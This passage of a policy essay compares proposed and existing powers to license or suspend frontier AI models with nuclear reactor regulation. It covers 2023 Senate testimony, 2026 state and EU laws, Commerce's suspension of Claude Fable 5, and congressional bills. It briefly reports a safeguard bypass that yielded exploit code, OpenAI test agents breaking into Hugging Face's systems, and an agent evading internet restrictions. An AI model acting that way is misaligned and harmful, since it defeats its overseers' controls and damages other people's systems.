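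This is a good argument for making companies test their models and hand over the results. It is less convincing as a reason to immediately let an agency refuse or revoke licenses, because the better tests may take years to develop and the agency would have to make decisions in the meantime. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a similar objection in 2026 to the White House's reviews of new models, complaining that nobody knew what made a model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough.

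The NRC has also worked with imprecise standards, but when it closed reactors in 1979, its engineers knew how an earthquake could cause an accident. AI regulators in 2023 knew less about how an AI system could cause harm.

### Defining the frontier

Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to decide who needs a license would be to measure the computing used to train a model. The government could set a threshold and change it as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents, but thought this would be harder.

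A limit based on computing is easy to measure, but a company with better data or algorithms might build a dangerous model while staying under it. A limit based on abilities follows the danger more closely, but the government has to test a model to find out whether the law covers it. That's awkward if the company needs a license before training, when there is no model to test. *Frontier AI Regulation* was written by people who disagreed about which definition to use.

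Merlin Stein, who co-wrote a report on FDA-style oversight of AI, avoided the word "frontier". He said in *An FDA for AI?*, an interview with Tech Policy Press, that the word had no specific meaning because the frontier is always moving.

A workable rule would filter first by computing power and then by abilities. Companies above the computing limit would have to notify the regulator and test their models, and only those with worrying results would face the strictest rules. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with computing power and refining the definition later. A two-step filter would still miss some models. Congress would also have to let the regulator update the limit, since a number fixed in a statute could soon cover too many companies or too few.

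### Protection for the companies already ahead

When the head of a leading company asks for a license requirement, it is reasonable to suspect that he wants to keep competitors out. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with Congress for regulation. Marcus warned that the rules might resemble greenwashing, with requirements that only big companies could meet and little effect on safety.

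If getting a license cost $10 million, a company spending $1 billion on a model would barely notice the 1 percent expense, but a startup spending $20 million would use half its budget. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* opposed licensing and called it part of an "onslaught" of AI regulation.

Altman replied that the rules should fall mainly on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. Small companies, independent researchers and most open-source projects would stay below the threshold. He argued that only a few companies could afford to train the most advanced models anyway, and that their small number made oversight easier.

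A high threshold answers much of the objection, but it doesn't help a startup that grows large enough to cross it. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that licensing could concentrate power, and proposed subsidies to help smaller companies comply, along with action against abuses of market dominance. At least seven of the paper's 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, although the paper noted that its authors did not necessarily agree with everything in it.

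A licensing regime that concentrates the industry by driving out small competitors could also make its main sanction, the loss of a license, less believable. If thousands of businesses depended on two or three licensed developers, closing one would disrupt all of them. A regulator might then hesitate, as the NRC seems to have done when it let San Onofre 1 restart in 1984.

### Models that anyone can copy

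Developers sometimes publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with suitable computers can then download the model, change it and run it without the developer's help. If a regulator later revoked the developer's license, those copies would keep working.

The same can happen by accident. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, and offered its weights to researchers who applied. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites in violation of Meta's terms. Researchers at Stanford then used LLaMA to build an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. They took it offline over concerns about cost and safety, but their code remained available. Later research suggested that such imitations did not match ChatGPT's abilities, so the episode shows how fast weights can spread but is weaker evidence that the best models can be copied cheaply.

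Supporters see this as a reason to require permission early. A deployment license would let the regulator examine a model before the developer published the weights, and a development license could require the developer to keep them secure. The power to order a stop would be much weaker on its own, because officials might notice a problem only after thousands of people had downloaded the model. The NRC, by contrast, can still shut down a reactor if it discovers a problem after the plant has started operating.

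But an American license cannot stop a foreign company from publishing its model. Anderljung and colleagues suggested regulating which models people in a country may use, so that companies could not escape the rules by moving abroad. This would work fairly well for a company that sells access through its own website and wants American customers, but it would be very hard to enforce against someone running a downloaded copy at home. Altman wanted global standards for this reason, and said American influence over the supply of advanced chips might help persuade other countries to accept them.

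### Who would run the agency

Blumenthal, who had spent 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general, warned that a new agency without money and scientific expertise would be useless. He told the witnesses, "you guys will run circles around 'em", and said that for every success in government regulation you could think of five failures.

Hawley worried that a regulator would come to serve the companies it was supposed to control. He said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". An exchange earlier in the hearing showed how easily this could start. Senator Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send the names of qualified people.

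Hawley suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. Lawsuits also work better when victims can identify the harm and trace it to a company, which might be difficult after a large cyberattack. The framework that Hawley and Blumenthal released in September combined licensing with lawsuits, so injured people could still have sued a developer if the industry had captured the licensing agency.

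*Frontier AI Regulation* recommended rotating officials between roles, making them wait before taking jobs with companies they had regulated, and involving independent experts and a wide range of interest groups. The Senate framework called for strong conflict-of-interest rules. These measures may reduce regulatory capture, but strict limits on later employment could make it harder to recruit AI experts, who have well-paid alternatives.

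Politicians could also capture the licensing process. Anderljung and colleagues warned that officials could abuse the power to restrict AI models for narrow political ends. A president who could influence licensing decisions might punish a developer whose models or executives he disliked. The dispute over the NRC's independence since 2025 suggests that even a commission whose members are legally protected from dismissal may not be safe from such pressure.

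### What became of the framework

Congress did not enact the framework in 2023 or 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* as a proposal when it collected the text in September 2024. In July 2024, the AI Now Institute wrote that requiring any kind of approval before AI products reached the market seemed "like a distant prospect", although support for such rules had been growing when it began its study of the FDA in early 2023.

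Altman's emphasis also changed. When he testified to the Senate again in May 2025, he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025). Blumenthal and Hawley continued to work together and introduced a bill later that year.

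## 2025 to December 2026: what an AI developer can lose under existing law and voluntary agreements

No American law requires a company to get a license before it trains or releases a frontier AI model. Congress had not changed that by December 1, 2026, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described members as still drafting and revising AI bills.

In an executive order of June 2, 2026, President Trump invited developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners get them. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in the section on this voluntary review authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

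Public authorities can still cost a developer money, customers or access to a market:

- The Commerce Department can require a license to export a model, as it did in June 2026.
- State attorneys general can seek penalties under frontier-AI laws.
- Federal agencies can stop buying from a developer. The Pentagon tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which the company was contesting in court in June.
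- The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, which could include breaking a public promise about safety.
- Foreign governments can restrict a model in their own markets.

### Three state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

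Each company writes its own framework, but California can penalize a company that ignores it, so part of self-regulation becomes a legal duty. The act does not let the state reject a weak framework or stop a company that pays the penalty and carries on. A penalty of $1 million would equal about 26 minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, although developers had to start registering with the state in November 2026. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law. None of the three states requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model.

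### Europe's stop power and China's filing rules

The European Commission has a much stronger sanction. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

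The European Commission can order a developer to stop offering a model in Europe, but the developer does not need the Commission's approval to start offering it. The developer of a very large model must only notify the Commission and reduce serious risks. A developer could also respond to an order by leaving the European market and selling the model elsewhere, whereas a utility cannot move its reactor to another country.

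China comes closer to a licensing regime. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. In practice, officials test the service and can delay its launch. They can also order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules.

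A Chinese technical standard from 2024 sets a passing score, which the Blumenthal–Hawley framework lacked. A company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. But much of the test concerns content that the government considers politically harmful, and a company can train a model or use it internally without filing. The Chinese rules work like a license to offer a service, so they provide little protection against a dangerous model that a company has not released.

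### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

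The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got past the safeguards, and Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said that the bypass could help make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. But Anthropic said the bypass had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about. Rozenshtein (2026) described both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* three days after the letter and thought the facts were still unclear.

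Anthropic's later tests support its account. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, suspending Fable 5 took little capability away from attackers. But Anthropic had an interest in that result, and the government may have worried about what else a similar bypass could unlock, since Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5.

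On June 26 the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also rejected harmless coding requests more often.

Anthropic had been cooperating with government testers for nearly two years, and the June 2 order had left government access to its most capable models voluntary. After losing the use of its two best models, the company offered considerably more. It promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, and provide computing power for joint research. Fortune (2026) interpreted the offer as an attempt to avoid another delay.

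### Whether Commerce had the authority

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets its officials require a single company to get a license for particular exports without first making a new rule. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this letter the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

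The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. One of Commerce's regulations also lets it require a license for exports that could end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

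Neither fits well. The regulation concerns particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners from every country. Commerce had also said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that members thought the department did not yet have that power.

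Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares Fable 5 with an ordinary computer program. Under Commerce's rules, a company in the United States can give a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program without exporting it, even though an expert might, with much work, reconstruct the source code. A Fable 5 user, by contrast, sees only the model's answers.

The department could reply by pointing to distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this. But distillation would justify limits on suspicious users better than a ban on every foreigner.

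No court settled the question. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued on June 23, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). It dropped the case after the government withdrew the directive (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Commerce could therefore issue such a directive again, and a developer could not be sure of winning in court.

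### How far developers should fear another suspension

The letter took effect faster than the NRC's order at Peach Bottom, which gave the owner 36 hours. But the NRC has to give reasons for an order, and the utility can ask for a hearing. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, and Commerce had not published a standard the company could have tried to meet beforehand.

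The letter stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out which of their users were foreign nationals. A developer that can verify nationality could obey a similar letter and keep selling to Americans. Export control is therefore an unreliable substitute for a power to stop domestic use of a dangerous model.

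If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together earned $20 million a day, an 18-day suspension would cost Anthropic $360 million in sales. By the formula used earlier for reactor repairs, a $60 million safeguard would be worth buying if it eliminated a 17 percent chance of another such suspension. The loss would be smaller if customers switched to Anthropic's older models, and larger if they moved permanently to a competitor.

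That reasoning holds only if better safeguards make a suspension less likely. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the order as vindicating the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic. If developers conclude that the government punishes companies it dislikes, they have more reason to improve their political connections than their safeguards.

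The suspension also hurt customers such as Legion, and Rozenshtein thought a long ban could weaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. The government therefore had reasons to end the dispute quickly, just as the NRC has reason to settle a dispute quickly when a region needs a reactor's power.

Officials can sometimes limit a model's release without issuing an order. On June 26, the day Commerce relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, another developer said it was limiting the release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. The arrangement resembles an NRC confirmatory action letter. Commerce had just suspended two of Anthropic's models, so the developer had reason to take the request seriously.

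### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* lists its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and after release;
- a team inside the company that checks whether the controls work;
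- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

PECo, which ran Peach Bottom, had a similar board committee while its executives were defending a weak recovery plan, so such a committee does not guarantee that directors will challenge executives.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. The accord creates no legal duty, sets no penalties, and provides for no federal agency to supervise the companies. If a signatory never hired an auditor, it would have broken a public promise, but the other signatories could do little except complain.

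The accord also lacks the common criteria and shared grades that made INPO's reviews uncomfortable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the AI companies have neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. Each could hire a different firm and agree to different tests, so the results would be hard to rank. An auditor that depends on one developer for its fees may also be reluctant to upset that developer.

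The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. If they adopted a shared set of tests and showed each other the results, the accord would look more like peer review.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the lessons of older industries

AI companies can develop shared standards through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes guidance, supports safety research and helps its members exchange information about threats. It does not inspect or grade them, and it has no equivalent of INPO's insurer. A member that ignored its advice would keep its right to sell models.

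In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) drew four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power for the Forum and a consortium around the US AI Safety Institute. In both industries, they argue, consortia of companies were key to improving safety because the companies had the expertise and resources to address new risks. They think AI consortia could also serve an important function, and they offer five recommendations to the consortia and two to national regulators.

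The case for sharing expertise is strong, as shown by the failure to share the lesson of Davis-Besse before the Three Mile Island accident. An AI developer that discovers a way around its safeguards could warn other developers. In June 2026 Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would cover how much new ability a bypass gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

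Aviation and nuclear power are imperfect precedents for a purely voluntary system. Airlines need government certificates to fly and utilities need licenses to run reactors, so their voluntary programs developed while a regulator could stop them from operating. The record of those programs can't show how well a consortium works when its members have no certificate or license to lose.

### Evaluators inside the companies

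On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI, an Indian news agency.

Peach Bottom is a good argument for placing evaluators inside AI companies for months at a time, because the contract engineers who worked alongside the plant's operators saw what INPO and the NRC had missed. An evaluator inside an AI company could likewise see how its staff treat a warning when they aren't expecting visitors.

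But the engineers could also take their complaint to the NRC, which had the power to close the plant. An evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI would need the freedom to report a problem outside the company and someone able to act on the report. The pledges themselves carry no sanction, and a company that found its evaluators too demanding could end the arrangement and suffer only some embarrassment.

### The companies' own pauses

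In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

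OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India. It said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of internal safety tests.

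These pauses are evidence against the view that companies stop only when a regulator makes them. Delays hurt a developer in a close race, and OpenAI and Anthropic accepted them without an order. But their motives are as hard to separate as the Tennessee Valley Authority's were when it closed Sequoyah in 1985. The two companies may have feared another incident, damage to their reputations, or a government order like the one in June.

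The companies did not need outside approval to restart. OpenAI decided what to pause, how long to wait and which safeguards were enough. PECo, by contrast, needed the NRC's approval to restart Peach Bottom.

### What a stop order could act on

A reactor is unusually easy to stop. It stands in one place, is too large to hide, and earns its owner nothing while idle. An AI model is a set of numbers, and an order that stops one use of it may not affect another.

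| What officials want to stop | What an order could do | What could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| A power reactor | Shut it down where it stands | Very little |
| A model that the developer hosts | Cut off customers within hours | The developer's own use of the model |
| A model in use only inside the company | Forbid further use or training | Models that officials don't know about |
| A model with published weights | Stop the developer from distributing more copies | Every copy that someone has already downloaded |
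| A data center | Stop its computers, or particular work on them | The same model running somewhere else |

Hosted models are the easiest to cut off. When customers use a model through Anthropic's website or programming interface, the weights stay on servers that the company controls, as Rozenshtein noted, so it can switch off access without touching them. This is simpler than closing a reactor in one respect, because reactor fuel still needs cooling after shutdown.

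The developer may have less to lose than a reactor operator, though. Anthropic continued to sell its other models during the suspension, while PECo had no other reactors at Peach Bottom that it could run. On the other hand, a frontier model can lose much of its value during a suspension if a competitor releases a better one, while a reactor that restarts after a year sells the same electricity as before.

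A company that has to stop selling a model can still use it internally. The June letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees, but not its American ones, from using the two models. A developer can also get much of a model's benefit before release, for example by having it write software or help train the next model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so a power that applied only to models on sale would not have prevented the attack.

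A government order could stop a model kept on its developer's servers, but it can do very little once the developer publishes the weights. Harvard Law Review notes that export law has an exception for software already in wide circulation, so a developer that published its model might even have a better defense than one that did not.

A data center, like a reactor, is a large physical site that officials could try to close. Data centers are full of expensive chips, and the biggest use hundreds of megawatts of electricity. But a single center may serve many customers, so closing it would also stop work unrelated to the dangerous model. A developer with a copy of the weights could resume elsewhere if it found enough chips.

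On November 16, 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted American chips in overseas data centers, Lau and colleagues reported.

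## 2025 to December 2026: proposals to license AI developers or stop their models

When the Commerce Department cut off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it relied on export law, because Congress had never given any agency direct power to stop a dangerous AI model. Members of Congress proposed several such powers in 2025 and 2026. Some plans would forbid a company to release a model until a public body approves it, but most would let the company release it and allow officials to stop it later.

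### Approval before release

The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

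Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The second covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary does not specify how broad the range must be, so a developer and the department could disagree about whether a model already on sale was illegal.

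The government would force a company that broke the ban or the pause to dissolve, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The sponsors call this the "corporate death penalty". Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid implies that penalties this severe would do little to deter minor violations. The department's power to withhold approval from a single model would probably matter more from day to day.

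Casar argued that AI was "less regulated than the average food truck", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, speaking for himself and not for his employer, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity".

Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington would license the company as well as its riskiest systems. Under her National AI Charter Act, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the conditions, which borrow from the oversight of national banks:

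- a company would need reapproval every ten years;
- high-risk systems would have to demonstrate safety in isolated government test facilities and get federal approval before release;
- federal inspectors could trigger an emergency shutdown by direct order;
- executives would certify compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury;
- an independent chief safety officer would report to each company's board.

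Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the plan. She argued that AI companies should have to accept conditions set by the public before they open, as banks, pharmaceutical firms and owners of nuclear plants already do.

Of all the proposals, the charter is closest to a reactor's operating license. It would cover how a company behaves, and the company would have to justify itself again when the charter expired. But a ten-year term is long for an industry whose best-known product, ChatGPT, was less than four years old when Jayapal released her framework. Between renewals, enforcement would depend mostly on the inspectors' shutdown power.

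Congress could also put any of the largest companies out of business by failing to vote. A company with enough allies in Congress might worry less about what inspectors thought of it.

Jayapal's other conditions would make the plan harder to pass. No company could own both AI infrastructure and AI systems, which would affect Amazon, whose headquarters is in her district. Boards would need a union representative and a public-interest advocate. The framework also does not define "AI company", so it is unclear how many ordinary businesses that use AI would need a charter.

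### Compulsory tests with no passing score

U.S. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal put licensing first in their 2023 framework, but postponed it in the bill they introduced two years later, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems. A developer would have to take part and, on request, hand over its code, training data and model weights. It could not release a system unless it complied, and breaking either rule would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

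The Energy Department would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found, but the bill sets no standard that a model must meet before release. A company could cooperate fully, get an alarming report and release the model the next day without breaking the law. The release rule also covers only systems that leave the developer's custody, so it would not prevent a company from using a dangerous model internally.

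The bill's main purpose is to collect evidence. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including licensing requirements based on the test results. The department would also prepare options for controlling superintelligence, possibly including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

This is a sensible answer to the objection that nobody has a reliable test for dangerous models, because officials would learn how to test before they had to refuse anyone a license. Until then, they would know more about dangerous models but couldn't keep them off the market.

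### Licenses for the evaluators

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would license the organizations that evaluate developers, but not the developers themselves.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, each with the duties of the tiers below it:

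| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
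| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Retain a licensed evaluator for continuous assessment |

A large developer may not build or run a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement just identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, so the requirement resembles a license only in form. A company that failed to file would owe $10,000 a day, which is 0.05% of sales for a developer that sells $20 million a day.

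The evaluators would face much stricter rules. To get a license, an organization would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. The Commerce Department would have to revoke the license if, for example, the evaluator lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Act never requires the NRC to revoke a reactor's license.

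An evaluator could also lose its license if a model it had approved proved too dangerous. It would have a defense if it had already reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. This would give evaluators a strong reason to report problems in writing, even though the developer is their client.

The bill would require the developer to give the evaluator unredacted records and access to its staff and systems. The evaluator would describe any limits on that access in a report sent to the developer and the government at the same time. In 1987, INPO had to argue with PECo before an INPO manager could read the company's interviews about sleeping operators. Under the bill, the government would learn of a similar refusal from the evaluator's next report, at most six months later.

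Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The NRC instead judges whether the public has adequate protection. A model with enormous expected benefits could pass the Act's test while posing a considerable risk of disaster.

Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have up to a year from the first suitable license to hire an evaluator. If Commerce used all of its time, those developers might not need an evaluator until about 18 months after the bill became law.

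Commerce could raise the thresholds for computing and spending but not lower them. If better methods let a company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

### Emergency orders from the Commerce Secretary

The FRONTIER Act's strongest sanction is an emergency order. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could use it to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. The order could therefore stop a company from using a model internally after it had stopped selling it.

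The Secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm would have to result from the model helping someone make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

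The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under a literal reading, the risk must exist now but the disaster need not be close, so Commerce could act early. A developer would surely argue that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, and a court might agree.

A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. If a developer earned $20 million a day from the suspended model, it would lose $2.7 billion in sales over the two orders. By the formula used earlier for reactor repairs, a $60 million safeguard would be worth buying if it removed a 2.2 percent chance of such a stop.

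A developer that ignored an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation. A developer with $20 million in daily sales might still profit from ignoring the order, so the bill also makes willful violations a crime.

### Anthropic's draft, which needs a judge

Anthropic shared its own draft bill with members of Congress in the fall of 2026. The bill also relies on outside evaluators, but it would make a model harder to stop. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the terms of the bill, which builds on a framework Anthropic published in June. The framework covers a developer of very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

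Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each company and its models, and would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model, but could not halt it itself. Every other federal agency would lose any power to suspend the model.

The thresholds for deaths and damage are similar to those in the FRONTIER Act, but the risk must be near-term and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts noted that, judging by the incidents leading companies had recently disclosed, AI had not yet caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The power could still apply, because the government would need to prove only a risk of such harm. But it would have to persuade a judge that a model that had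 caused limited damage could soon cause much more.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in this arrangement after losing the use of two models for 18 days. A judge would have asked Commerce for the specific reasons that Anthropic said the June letter lacked. But a judge has no engineers to test the model and would have to choose between rival experts.

### Drafts and outlines without a final text

In 2026, Republicans John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chairman, began negotiating another bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on their unpublished draft. Under the draft, developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A developer could challenge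 that decision in court. The negotiators were still debating how much power to give the government and who should run the tests.

The power to block a release comes close to a licensing regime without requiring every developer to apply. However, if officials had to find out about a model and object before its release, the developer could release it whenever they failed to act, whereas a licensing regime would keep it off the market until they approved it.

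In November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and an outside check on companies' work. It would also create "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

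Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act at about the same time. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarized, her new version would require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI to help build better AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 shortly before the midterm elections, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. In July, Warner had published a framework under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would lead testing of AI models. One part of that framework has the same name as the House plan, the SAFE AI Act, but is separate from it.

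Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two further House proposals. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents, so the order would come after some of the harm had occurred. Ro Khanna planned a bill to prohibit models capable of improving themselves until a series of safeguards was in place. Employees who disabled technical safeguards could face criminal penalties.

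### The main proposals compared

| Proposal | Who is covered | Permission first? | What triggers a stop | Who decides, and how fast | What the developer could lose | Role of reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers of advanced AI | Yes | Superintelligence, breaking the pause, or no approval | New department, before deployment | Approval, or the whole company | Scientists advise the department |
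| National AI Charter Act | "AI companies", not defined | Yes, for the company and its high-risk systems | Inspectors' order, or no renewal | Inspectors by direct order; Congress or a new authority every ten years | Use of the system, or the charter | Certified nonprofits may test systems in use |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developers of advanced AI | No, but they must take part in tests | Refusing to take part | Energy Department runs the tests | The right to release, and at least $1 million a day | Independent tests where feasible |
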